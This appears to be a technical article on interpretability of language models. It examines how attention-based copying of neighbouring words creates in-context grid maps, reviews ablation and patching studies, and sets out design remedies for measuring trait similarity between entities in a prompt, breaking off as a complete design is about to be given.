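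$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is the random vector for word *i*, and *N*(*i*) is the set of its neighbours on the grid. PCA of the original vectors shows a shapeless cloud, but after this one step it shows a clear 4 by 4 grid.

We can work out the expected similarities by hand. Random vectors this long are almost perpendicular, so all the cosines start near 0. Scale each vector to length 1 and take two adjacent words, *a* and *b*, in the middle of the grid, where every word has four neighbours:

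$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde{a} &= a + \tfrac{1}{4}(b + \text{three other words}) \\
\tilde{b} &= b + \tfrac{1}{4}(a + \text{three other words})
\end{aligned}
$$

No word on the grid is next to both *a* and *b*, so their vectors have only *a* and *b* in common. Each contributes 1/4 to the dot product, which is therefore 1/2. The squared length of each vector is 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25, so the cosine is 0.5/1.25 = 0.40.

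Two words diagonal to each other in the middle of the grid have vectors that don't include each other's word, but they share two neighbours. Each shared neighbour adds 1/16 to the dot product, so the cosine is 0.125/1.25 = 0.10.

| Pair of words | Cosine before mixing | Cosine after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent, both in the middle | 0 | 0.40 |
| Diagonal, both in the middle | 0 | 0.10 |
| A corner word and its neighbour | 0 | 0.59 |
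| Three or more steps apart | 0 | 0 |

Each corner word has only two neighbours, and each neighbour supplies half of the mixture, so corner words become more like their neighbours than other words do. This fits the squeezed edges in Park and colleagues' plots. They attribute the squeezing to the walk visiting outer words less often.

Dirichlet energy also falls. The 24 pairs of neighbours account for 20% of the total squared distance between all pairs of words before mixing and 11% after. Because copying would produce such a fall, it is not evidence that the model is minimising anything.

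PCA recovers the whole grid, even though words three steps apart are still unrelated, because averaging over neighbours strengthens some patterns and weakens others. In each of the 4,096 dimensions, every word has a random number, and these 16 numbers contain a bit of every possible pattern. A pattern that rises smoothly from left to right grows by about 78%, because neighbours have similar values. A checkerboard pattern disappears, because the average of a word's neighbours is the opposite of its own value. The left-to-right and top-to-bottom patterns end up strongest, so PCA finds them first, and together they form a map.

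### Does a copied word keep its direction?

The toy model adds each neighbour's vector unchanged, but, as Arditi acknowledges, an actual head first multiplies it by the low-rank matrix *W<sub>O</sub>W<sub>V</sub>*, which can also change its direction. The low rank may not matter much for this task, because a head in the language model can pass on up to 128 dimensions, which is plenty to distinguish 16 words.

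Changing the direction of the copies matters more. Suppose they arrive at full strength but perpendicular to all the original word vectors. Two adjacent words share no neighbours, and the copy each receives of the other is now perpendicular to the other's original vector, so their cosine after mixing is 0. The cosine of the two diagonal words is still 0.10, so PCA would no longer place neighbours together. After one round, adjacent words in the middle would be more alike than diagonal ones only if each copy had a cosine of more than 0.25 with its original.

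So if one round of mixing creates the map, copied words must keep a fair amount of their original direction. This contrasts with Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that models largely store the previous character's trait in separate directions. The results are compatible because the first concerns the identities of single words in Llama-3.1-8B, while the second concerns traits that Qwen3-32B infers from whole descriptions and stores at full stops. The separation found for traits may not apply to everything that attention copies.

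There is some evidence that copied words keep part of their direction. Arditi plotted the 200 individual vectors from the end of a walk on the same two components as the averages. The vector for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg". Same-direction copying would produce this pattern, although the plot shows only two of 4,096 dimensions.

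*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) compares the planes in which the maps lie. The planes were very similar across ten runs with the same words in the same places on the grid, but barely aligned when the same words were rearranged. If the model had dedicated directions for grid coordinates, the plane should have stayed roughly the same. Under neighbour mixing it should change, because the left-to-right direction is roughly the vectors of the words on the right minus those on the left, and rearranging the grid puts different words on each side.

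### Why the map appears late

Previous-token heads work from the start of the walk, but the map becomes clear only after many tokens. The averaging can't explain this delay. Arditi's 200-token window contains each word about 12 times on average, wherever it falls in the walk, so one round of mixing should produce much the same map after 300 tokens as after 1,400.

For a fuller account, Arditi refers to the theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025). Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original grid study, but in this paper they treat the fall in energy as a consequence of how attention mixes words, not as the cause of the map.

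The theory assumes that attention at a word goes to earlier occurrences of the same word, to earlier occurrences of its neighbours, to all words in general or to the first token of the prompt. As the text gets longer, the vectors for each word settle towards a single vector *z<sub>x</sub>* that depends only on the word. Each layer then updates that vector:

$$z'_x = \rho_A\, z_x + \rho_B \sum_{y \in N(x)} p_{xy}\, z_y + c$$

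The weights *ρ<sub>A</sub>* and *ρ<sub>B</sub>* are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. The numbers *p<sub>xy</sub>* add up to 1 and are larger for neighbours that appear more often. The last term, *c*, is the same for every word, so PCA removes it. A feed-forward network then transforms the result, but the team proves that this doesn't stop the process as long as the transformation is well behaved.

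This is close to a graph convolution, in which each node of a network repeatedly takes in an average of its neighbours. It resembles Arditi's mixing step but happens in every layer, so a little mixing per layer can have a large effect. For example, suppose each of 26 layers keeps every word's vector and adds a tenth of its neighbours' average. By the last layer, the left-to-right pattern is about seven times as strong as at the start, and the checkerboard pattern has shrunk to about 6% of its original strength.

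The theory also partly explains the delay. The gap between a word's vector at token *k* and the vector it settles towards is at most a constant divided by √*k*, so four times as much text halves the upper limit on the gap. The map should therefore sharpen as the walk goes on. But a smoothly shrinking limit doesn't predict when a map will become visible or explain why the reorganisation Park and colleagues describe is sudden.

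The theory also doesn't fully fit the ablations. The gradual settling relies on attention to neighbours throughout the walk, and induction heads are an obvious source of this attention, since they attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. But the map was still present at the end of the walk when Arditi switched off the top 32 induction heads. Other heads may also attend to neighbours, or the gradual settling may have another cause.

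Yang and colleagues checked their assumptions on Llama-3.1-8B and found that more than 72% of the attention went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. This is weaker support than it sounds, because attention spread evenly over the walk would give about 28% to the same word and its neighbours, and attention to the first token doesn't distinguish between words.

The results also matched a more specific prediction, that total energy would fall across the layers while the energy in the smoothest patterns rose. That rise explains why the total doesn't reach zero. The predicted components also matched the squeezed edges of the map. The theory takes the attention weights as given, and its main version leaves out residual connections. According to an appendix that adds them, these connections can slow the process but not prevent it.

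### Beyond one grid

Arditi studied only the 4 by 4 grid, but the map is not specific to that grid or to one model. Park and colleagues found similar results in two other Llama models and two Gemma 2 models. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, but found that the models made little use of the map. In some combinations of model and graph, the map formed early and then got worse, which neither Arditi's explanation nor the theory obviously predicts.

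For the ring, Park and colleagues gave the model random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk, so only the second word of each pair was sure to follow a neighbour. Mixing should still produce a ring, at roughly half strength, because the unrelated words before the first word of each pair average out. The map did appear. "Apple" and "orange" started close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits, and were almost opposite each other by layer 26, as on the ring.

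Existing similarities can persist in a new context. When the team arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. If this extends to people, context may affect the overall similarity of famous names less than that of names the model knows little about.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that local copying is enough to form the map. They gave Llama-3.1-8B alternating stretches of two walks over the same 16 words, one on a grid and one on a ring. When the context contained equal amounts of each, PCA showed both shapes in perpendicular sets of directions. They argue that local copying would have blended the two graphs into one, and conclude that the model both copies and infers structure.

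This part of Kowalyshyn and colleagues' evidence is not very strong. Principal components are always perpendicular to one another, so two shapes that appear in different components will be too. Both graphs can also remain visible in a blend. If each word receives an average of its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, mixing strengthens the smooth patterns of both graphs. When the two arrangements are unrelated, these patterns mostly differ, and PCA can find both. The normalised energy they report for the ring also rose from 0.785 early in the walk to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, although a better fit should lower it. Their experiments on the model's predictions are separate evidence.

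### From words in a walk to characters in a list

The random walk is the best evidence that adjacent words in a text can develop similar representations even when they have nothing else in common. Applying this finding to characters described in a text takes several further steps.

One difference between the random walk and a list of characters is repetition. In a walk of 1,400 words, each word appears about 88 times on average, and the map comes from averages over many of these occurrences. A character in a list usually has one description, so there is nothing to average. This could make the effect on a single pair larger, because everything Bob receives from the preceding description comes from Alice's, whereas a word in the middle of the grid receives only a quarter of its mixture from each neighbour. It could also make the effect smaller, because a single vector contains detail that an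 average over many occurrences would remove.

Copying also goes both ways in a walk. "Apple" sometimes comes before "bird" and sometimes after it, so each word's average vector includes information copied from the other. In a list that describes Alice before Bob, copying can only go from Alice's description to Bob's vectors.

The distances also differ. In the walk, a neighbour is one token away, which is where a previous-token head attends. A copy of Alice's trait has to travel further to reach Bob's full stop, through a chain of heads or a head that attends further back, and its direction may change on the way. We can therefore learn little from the walk about how much of Alice's trait reaches Bob's full stop or whether it raises the cosine similarity between Alice's and Bob's representations.

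Finally, the prompt gives the words in a walk no properties except which words they appear next to. The walk puts grid neighbours next to each other in the text, so a researcher can't tell whether the model represents the grid or only the order of the text. With characters, a researcher can separate shared properties from text order, since Alice and Carol can both be tall even when the text mentions Bob between them.

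## Does the model use the similarity that context creates?

Arditi called the map of the grid a by-product of copying. Even if copying produced the similarity between representations, the model could still use that similarity in its computation.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it. The same information can be deployable for one task and inert for another. For example, Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen3-32B used the previous character's trait to compare neighbouring characters but not to answer questions about a single character.

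A model can also use copied information without using the similarity that the copy creates. For example, an induction circuit has to find the copy of "apple" in the vector at "bird", but it would work just as well if that copy had its own direction and left the cosine between the two words' vectors at zero. A model that used the similarity itself might instead predict "bird" after "apple" because their vectors are close.

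Correlations can't show which of these happens. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested a model on walks on a 6 by 6 grid at five lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens. As the walks got longer, the vectors followed straighter paths and the model's scores for valid next words rose with the straightness (*r* = 0.99). But any two quantities that grow steadily with length will correlate strongly over five points. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its vectors and see how its answers change.

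### Removing the map

Ransome deleted the map from Llama-3.1-8B's vectors and measured how much probability the model still gave to valid next words. The map's plane varies a little between walks, even with the same words in the same places, so Ransome took the two main components from each of ten walks, ran PCA on those 20 directions and kept the top three, which accounted for 93.3% of the variation among them. The test used ten walks of 1,500 tokens, and as a control Ransome deleted three random directions instead. In other runs, Ransome switched off the 32 heads identified, following Arditi, as the main copying heads.

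| What Ransome removed | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| nothing | 89.4% |
| three random directions | 89.7% |
| the three map directions | 69.5% |
| 32 copying heads | 28% |
| 32 copying heads and the map directions | 20% |

With both removed, the model performs at chance. Ransome puts chance at 18.8%, which assumes that every word is equally likely to be the current one. But a walk spends more time on the middle words, which have more neighbours, so chance is about 19.8%.

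Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how the copying heads help the model predict, though not all of it. The drop from 89.4% to 69.5% shows that the model uses something in those three directions, but it is less clear that it uses the map.

Deleting three random directions is a weak control, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain about 0.07% of a typical vector's squared length, and deleting them does almost nothing. The map directions contain much more. In Arditi's toy model, the two main components hold about a third of the variation among the 16 words. The map directions are also combinations of the words' own vectors, so deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart, and an induction circuit has to tell them apart to work. A fairer control would delete other directions that distinguish the words equally well but are unrelated to the grid.

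A walk can always step back to the word it just left, so a model that simply repeated that word would score 100% without any map. Deleting the map directions also deletes part of the copied previous word, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

Ransome also found that with the 32 copying heads switched off, deleting the map lowered accuracy further, from 28% to 20%. If the map helped only through those heads, deleting it should have changed nothing. Ransome takes a similar result with only two heads switched off to mean that something else also helps build the map. It could equally mean that the three directions still hold part of each word's identity. All of this comes from one researcher's blog post and one arrangement of the words.

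The map alone isn't enough for good predictions. When Arditi switched off the top induction heads, the map remained but accuracy more than halved. Accuracy still rose as the walk got longer, whereas it levelled off without the top previous-token heads. This is compatible with Ransome's result, because a model could use the map and still need the induction heads.

### Two layouts at once

Two layouts appeared after alternating grid and ring walks, and Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama-3.1-8B infers structure rather than only copying. Their main text does not test this against a neighbour-mixing baseline, but we can work one out from Arditi's toy model.

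Suppose each word's vector has added to it half the average of its grid neighbours' vectors and half the average of its ring neighbours' vectors. If the two arrangements are unrelated, the grid's left-to-right pattern grows by about 40% and the ring's smoothest pattern by about 45%, while a typical pattern hardly grows. Both layouts would then be among the strongest components, so a blend made by copying from neighbours can look like two separate maps.

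Averaging makes the result even harder to interpret. Each word's average includes occurrences from both ring and grid stretches, and the preceding word is a neighbour in whichever layout the stretch follows. The average can therefore show both layouts even if no single vector contains more than one.

The rise in the ring's normalised Dirichlet energy may not be real, since the later value of 0.828 has a stated spread of 0.076. By the team's formula, 16 unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, and the same vectors after one full round of neighbour mixing would score 0.40. Mixing at about a quarter of full strength gives 0.83, so weak copying could account for the measured value.

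The case for inference therefore rests more on their interventions. They made 200 pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended on the same word. They then used activation patching to copy the last token's whole residual stream from one run into the other, and measured how far the predictions moved towards the graph of the run it came from. On a scale where 1 is a complete change, the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. An effect near 1 is almost guaranteed by layer 30 of this 32-layer model, because the last token's vector nearly determines the answer by then.

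Patching also raised the scores of valid steps that had never appeared in the prompt receiving the patch. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat this as evidence against simple copying, but the patch could have carried over an answer that an induction circuit had already found in the prompt that supplied it. That prompt was a 1,400-token walk on the graph where those steps are valid, long enough to use each connection dozens of times. A stronger test would use connections that appear in neither prompt.

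In the steering experiment, the team averaged the last token's vector over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, then added the difference between the averages to new ring prompts. At five times its natural size, this vector moved the model's predictions 0.449 of the way to its grid predictions. A random vector of equal length moved them 0.019, and a vector made from shuffled labels moved them −0.006, so the predictions do respond to this direction. At its natural size, though, the vector moved them only 0.087 of the way, and it had little effect on the predictions for particular connections that the prompt had not shown.

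Some of the steering effect could come from word frequency. In a grid walk, the middle words appear twice as often as the corner words, whereas on a ring all words are equally common. If the words kept their places across prompts, a vector that only made the middle words more likely would move predictions towards the grid, and neither control would have this effect.

The team's remaining argument is that the model needed less text to learn the ring than the grid, which they attribute to a preference for simpler structures. Copying would produce the same difference. The ring has 16 connections and the grid has 24, so the model sees every valid step sooner in a walk on the ring.

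### A delay or a new rule

If the model had a map it could use, it should be able to answer other questions about the grid. Lepori and colleagues tested this with the four models in which they had replicated the map, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

Their first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. In one version, the walk began the model's own response, so the next word followed directly. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second, even though the maps were about equally good in both and, if anything, slightly better in the second. Extending the walks to 1,500 tokens didn't help.

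This is what we would expect if the predictions came from induction circuits. At the end of the walk, the current token is a word from the grid, so an induction head can find what followed that word earlier. After the formatting tokens, the current token is not a word from the walk, so the model must first look up where the walk ended. The map is still present when formatting tokens follow the walk, because copying had already put it into the walk's vectors.

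In the second experiment, the models were given a walk, then word pairs that followed a rule, such as "move two steps down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 by 4 grid, they reached about 40% accuracy for one-step and two-step rules, and they did worse on most of the other combinations. Even 40% is not much better than simple guessing. For the one-step rule, Lepori and colleagues calculate that picking any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time. For the two-step rule, the six example pairs and the new word account for 13 of the 16 words, so a guess among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

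The models could learn the rules themselves. When the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the same grid. So their difficulty was in carrying the layout over from the walk to the examples, where they needed it. Consistent with this, the words' representations were arranged less like a grid in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing would also produce this difference, because in the examples a word no longer follows its grid neighbour.

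Lepori and colleagues conclude that these representations are largely inert. Their experiments support this conclusion for the tasks they tested, but the researchers didn't remove the map during the original walk, where Ransome's deletion did some damage.

### Demonstrations from other grids

The models can do better when they are shown examples of the whole task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a two-step task with fruit names on five kinds of graph, including the 4 by 4 grid. Before the final question, they showed the model up to 32 demonstrations, each containing a walk of 48 to 80 steps, example pairs and a correct answer. The fruits were in different places every time, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a demonstration and had to get the layout from the last walk.

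Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in all three Qwen3 models studied most closely, on all five graphs. It rose even when the demonstrations used graphs of a different shape from the one in the question.

Adding demonstrations did not make the map in the last walk clearer. The team trained a probe to tell from two words' vectors whether they were neighbours, and scored it by how often it ranked a random neighbouring pair above a random non-neighbouring pair, so guessing would score 0.5. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, the probe scored 0.78 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. But the directions that encoded the map changed. At the last layer, the overlap between the planes was 0.19 between no demonstrations and 16, compared with 0.88 between 16 and 32, where 0 means perpendicular planes and 1 means identical ones.

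To see whether the model used the map, Matsutani and colleagues deleted the probe's directions from the vectors for the words in the last walk, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this 20 times. As a control, they deleted random directions, scaled so that each deletion changed the vectors by the same amount. This is a better control than Ransome's. In all 15 combinations of model and graph they tested, deleting the map did more harm relative to the control when the prompt included demonstrations than when it didn't, and the difference was statistically significant in 12.

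The averages over the 15 combinations, calculated from the team's results, make the finding look weaker:

| Average fall in the log probability of the right answer | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Map directions deleted | 0.085 | 0.083 |
| Random directions deleted | 0.176 | 0.062 |

On average, deleting the map cut the probability of the right answer by about 8%, both with and without demonstrations. The difference comes from the control, a random deletion, which became much less harmful with demonstrations. Matsutani and colleagues could reply that demonstrations make the model less sensitive to damage in general, so an unchanged effect means that it relies on the map more. That is reasonable if both deletions cause the same general damage, but without demonstrations the random deletion was more harmful than the map deletion in 14 of the 15 combinations, which makes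 it an odd baseline. The map deletion was also incomplete, since a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored about 0.7 after 20 rounds.

Much of the improvement in accuracy comes simply from ruling out wrong answers. The demonstrations teach the model that the answer is never a word already used in the examples, which leaves three candidates on the 4 by 4 grid. When the team shuffled the last walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Elimination isn't the full explanation, because with demonstrations the models chose correctly among the three candidates more often than the one in three expected by chance.

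Stronger models seem to benefit more from the walk. GPT-6.1-Terra, a closed model from OpenAI, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and shuffling the walk clearly lowered its accuracy. Its answers were limited to 16 tokens and its written reasoning was turned off, so it probably worked out the layout internally. Outsiders can't inspect its vectors to tell whether it used a map like the one in Llama or a different method.

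### Copies, maps and characters

Together, the four studies suggest that models rely heavily on the heads that copy neighbouring words and use some of the information in the directions where the map appears. A model can have a clear map and still fail a task that the map would make easy. Demonstrations may make models use the map more, but the evidence is indirect, and the strongest gains come from models whose vectors outside researchers can't inspect.

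None of the four studies changed how similar two words' vectors were while leaving the rest of the information in them unchanged. So we don't know whether a model ever treats neighbouring words as related because their vectors are close, or only uses the copied words that happen to bring the vectors closer.

For Alice and Bob, the equivalent mistake would be treating Bob as tall because his vector resembles Alice's. In Bogdan and Lindsey's tests, Alice's trace in Bob's sentence had almost no such effect, but the trace was mostly in separate directions, so it would have added little to the cosine similarity between their vectors. A more direct test would be to copy Alice's tallness into Bob's vector, in the same direction it has in hers and at the strength attention normally gives it, and then ask the model about Bob's height.

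## Comparing entities by similarity without mistaking nearness for meaning

The similarity that context creates can distort a study of traits whether or not the model uses it, because the researcher chooses the order in which a prompt describes its characters. A list of eight characters shows how much that order can matter.

### How list order can create a result

Suppose a prompt lists four tall characters and four cool ones, and the model's vectors encode neither trait. Suppose also that being neighbours in the list adds 0.20 (an assumed value) to the cosine similarity of two characters. Eight characters form 28 pairs, of which 12 share a trait, 16 don't, and seven are neighbours.

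| Order of the list | Same-trait pairs that are neighbours | Different-trait pairs that are neighbours | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tall characters, then all the cool ones | 6 of 12 | 1 of 16 | +0.0875 |
| Tall and cool characters alternating | 0 of 12 | 7 of 16 | −0.0875 |
| Random order, on average | 3 of 12 | 4 of 16 | 0 |

In the grouped list, nearness raises the average similarity of same-trait pairs by 0.20 × 6/12 = 0.10, and of different-trait pairs by 0.20 × 1/16 = 0.0125. The gap of 0.0875 looks like evidence that the model represents the traits. In the alternating list, the same model seems to represent characters with the same trait as less alike than characters with different traits.

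### Randomising the order

In a random order, every pair has a 7 in 28 chance of being neighbours, so nearness adds an expected 0.05 to both averages and the expected gap is zero. A single random order can still produce a gap, since only 18 of the 70 ways to arrange four tall and four cool characters give a gap of exactly zero. The standard deviation of the gap is about 0.038. Using a fresh random order in each of 100 prompts reduces the error in the average to about 0.004, while reusing one order in all 100 leaves it at about 0.038.

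Counterbalancing means choosing a set of orders whose effects cancel. Reversing the list doesn't help, because the same pairs are still neighbours. Using the grouped order in half the prompts and the alternating order in the other half cancels the effect of being neighbours. But characters two places apart then share a trait in 10 cases out of 12, so if being two places apart added 0.10 to the similarity, a false gap of about 0.035 would remain between same-trait and different-trait pairs. Random orders avoid this because, on average, they balance every distance.

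Randomising the order of entities takes almost no effort, and Bogdan and Lindsey drew names and traits at random for their short lists. Neighbours remain just as alike, but nearness no longer favours one kind of pair, so the remaining effect adds noise. Published comparisons of the same entities in random and fixed orders are hard to find, so how much randomising helps in a real model is unknown.

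### Reassigning the traits

A researcher can also keep the names and their positions fixed and change only who has which trait. For example, Alice and Carol could both be tall in one version of the prompt, while in the other Alice is tall and Carol is cool. Alice's vector is identical in both versions because later text can't affect it, so any change in their similarity comes from Carol's vector.

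Bogdan and Lindsey used this kind of swap to test how Qwen3-32B finds the tall character's name. Alice was tall and Carol was funny in one list, and they exchanged traits in the other, so both prompts contained both traits.

Changing one character's trait leaves the influence of the other characters' traits in place. In the earlier example with half-strength copying in the original directions, Alice is tall and Bob is cool. The cosine between Alice and Carol is 0.62 if Carol is tall and 0.27 if she is cool. Carol's trait has much less effect on her cosine with Bob, which is 0.76 if she is cool like him and 0.71 if she is tall, because Bob's vector also contains tallness copied from Alice. If Alice is cool instead, the cosine between Bob and Carol is 0.83 if Carol is cool and 0.57 if she is tall. Reassigning all the traits at random is therefore better than changing one character's trait in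 an otherwise fixed list.

A researcher can avoid testing for the word "tall" by describing the trait in different words each time in the prompt, but then also has to check that readers, or the model itself, recognise the trait in every description.

### Putting filler between descriptions

If nearby text has the most influence, filler between the characters' descriptions should make their representations more independent. Some evidence comes from work on avoiding recomputing a long prompt after a small edit. In *PatchKV*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced a passage in the middle of a prompt and measured how much the value vectors of the unchanged tokens after it shifted. The cosine similarity between old and new vectors was 0.68 to 0.75, depending on the model, for tokens right after the edited passage, and 0.97 to 0.99 for tokens at the far end of the prompt.

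Value vectors are related to the residual stream but not identical to it. The distance at which they settled varied between the three models, so no single length of filler will suit every study. Small differences can also matter. Recomputing only the tokens near the edit let the models reproduce the correct continuation exactly in 81% to 87% of cases. Also recomputing the distant blocks that received the most attention raised this to 95% to 97%.

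Filler can change how a model keeps track of entities. Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between groups of entities, up to 500 tokens at a time. This blurred the position signal and made Gemma-2-2B rely less on the name in the question and slightly more on position. A researcher who adds filler may therefore reduce copying but end up studying a somewhat different mechanism.

The choice of filler also affects results, so an effect that appears with only one kind of filler may be due to that filler. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) compares filler blocks with the same number of tokens in models that process both text and images. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a block of spaces raised a probe's score by 40.9 points, while Latin placeholder text lowered it by 0.9. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, the placeholder text raised the score by 30.8 points, but the same tokens in a shuffled order lowered it by 1.0.

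### Adjusting for distance afterwards

Researchers who already have their data can try to remove the effect of nearness with a regression:

$$\cos(h_i, h_j) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{same}_{ij} + \beta_2\,|i-j| + \text{effects of list position} + \text{error}$$

Here *i* and *j* are the characters' places in the list, and *same<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if they share a trait and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β*<sub>1</sub> estimates how much sharing a trait adds to the similarity of two characters a given distance apart in the list. The list-position effects could include a separate term for pairs with the first character, whose trait persists longest.

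This works only if the regression correctly models how similarity changes with distance. In the eight-character example, nearness affects only neighbours, but the regression assumes that similarity changes linearly with distance. It shrinks the false gap from 0.0875 to 0.0175 for the grouped list, but only from −0.0875 to −0.07 for the alternating list.

Giving each distance its own coefficient would let similarity change with distance in any way, and would remove the false gap from the grouped list. But all ten pairs four or more places apart in that list have different traits, so only the other 18 pairs would help estimate the effect of the trait. The method fails in the alternating list because two characters share a trait exactly when their distance is even. No regression can separate trait from distance there without assuming something about how similarity changes with distance.

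Distance terms are therefore most useful alongside random orders, where they reduce the noise from nearness. They can't replace a good order. Clear published examples of either distance terms or counterbalancing applied to entities in a prompt are hard to find.

### Shuffling the trait labels

A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The researcher leaves the vectors unchanged, shuffles the labels "tall" and "cool" among the characters in each prompt, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of shuffles, the share of gaps at least as large as the real one is the *p*-value. Shuffling within prompts preserves each prompt's text and the distances between its characters.

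The test doesn't correct for a bad order. In a single grouped list where only nearness matters, the gap of 0.0875 is the largest that any of the 70 possible labellings produces. Only two labellings reach it, the real one and the one with tall and cool swapped, so the *p*-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The false result is therefore statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The test assumes that every labelling was equally likely, which is true only if the researcher assigned the traits at random.

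*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) matches sentences with others that share their syntax or meaning and compares how the two sets of vectors are arranged. Shuffling the matches reduced the similarity to about zero, so the original similarity depended on matching the right sentences. For characters in shared prompts, though, shuffling labels across all the prompts could break the link with the surrounding text as well as the link with the trait, so a drop to zero wouldn't show which link mattered.

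### Why the prompt is the unit

A hundred prompts with eight characters each yield 2,800 pairwise similarities, but far fewer independent observations. Each character's vector is part of seven of the 28 pairs in its prompt, so anything unusual about it affects all seven. All 28 pairs also depend on the same text. A standard test that treats the 2,800 values as independent can make a result look much more certain than it is.

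It is safer to calculate one gap per prompt and treat the 100 gaps as the data. To get a confidence interval, the researcher can draw 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and average their gaps. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Each draw takes a whole prompt with all its pairs, for the same reason that Bogdan and Lindsey kept each prompt's vectors together when they divided their data for probes. Versions of the same prompt with different traits also have to stay together.

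Resampling measures noise but can't reveal a bias that all the prompts share. If all 100 used the grouped order, each would contain the same false gap, and the interval could be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

### Giving each character a separate prompt

Describing each entity in a separate prompt completely prevents copying between descriptions. If the prompts use the same template, its text and the model's encoding of first place in a list still add about the same amount to the similarity of every pair.

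The template shouldn't begin with the character's name, because the first token can distort similarity scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of related words by averaging the vectors of their tokens. In early tests on models that read only earlier text, the cosine similarity was close to 1.000 for almost any pair, even random ones, because one early token dominated the average. The researchers had to leave out the first token to get useful results.

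A single template can also have its own quirks, so it is better to use several. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies entities with made-up names that belong to a tree of categories. It averages the cosine similarities over all its templates so they reflect the entities more than the phrasing around them. Entities that shared a more specific category had higher similarity on average.

Separate and joint processing have been studied more in document search, where a model turns each passage into a vector and looks for the passage closest to a query. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) gives the example "He became emperor in 1804." Processed alone, the sentence is hard to connect with Napoleon. Processing the whole document first supplies the missing context, but it also lets information leak between passages. The paper's training method, InSeNT, is therefore designed to keep passages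 from the same document distinguishable.

Some confusion remains even after this training. In *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with InSeNT failed to rank the right passage first for 6,976 of 19,974 queries. In 82% of these failures, another passage from the same document scored higher than the right one. For example, one query asked how many goals the footballer Gonçalo Ramos scored in the 2019–20 UEFA Youth League, and the model ranked a passage about his 2022–23 season above the right one.

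The team then trained models to distinguish each correct passage more strongly from its closest competitor in the same document, and gave the attention heads information about where passages begin and end. In the football example, the right passage rose from 80th place to first. With one of the larger models, the average score on eight search tasks rose from 76.1 to 78.4. This is evidence that shared context can make passages hard to tell apart. But passages from one document also share a subject, so they would be fairly similar even if the model processed them separately. The main models in the study also process text in both directions, unlike most text generators.

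We can't use separate prompts to study relations between entities. If Bob is the only entity in his prompt, his vector can't encode that he came after Alice or that his trait conflicts with hers.

### Blocking attention between descriptions

A researcher can instead keep all the characters in one prompt and stop the tokens in each description from attending to earlier descriptions. This keeps the order and token positions the same. The block has to apply at every layer and cover any text between the descriptions, because information about Alice could otherwise reach the tokens describing Bob through a token that attended to her description.

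Blocking attention between parts of a text puts the model in an unfamiliar state, since it learned to process text without such gaps. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, blocked attention between the passages a model needed to answer a question, but let the question attend to all of them. The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on four benchmarks fell from 66.1% to 49.9%. After 500 to 1,000 steps of training with the block in place, it rose to 70.0%. A version trained on the same data without the block averaged 71.3%, so most of the original loss came from the model's inexperience with blocked attention, not from missing information.

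*KV Packet* (2026) reports that when engineers process documents separately and then join the results, attention spikes at the start of every document because the model treats each one as the beginning of a text. *APE* (2025) reports that the keys and values from separately processed texts are similar at most positions, but that the remaining mismatches still severely reduce accuracy. High similarity to normal activations therefore doesn't show that a model is working normally. Letting every description attend to the opening tokens of the prompt might keep the model from treating each description as a new text, but this is an inference from the attention spikes.

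The way a researcher blocks attention also matters. Setting the weights to zero after softmax, as He and colleagues did, reduces the total information a token receives. Blocking before softmax keeps the total weight at 1 but makes the token attend more to the remaining tokens. Either method can produce vectors that the model would not normally produce.

If two characters become less alike after blocking, the cause may be either reduced copying or general damage. One control for general damage is to block the same amount of attention elsewhere, such as within descriptions or to the introduction. Arditi used a similar control in the grid task by also switching off random heads.

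### A complete design

Several of these remedies work well together. To test whether a model represents tallness, a study could proceed as follows:

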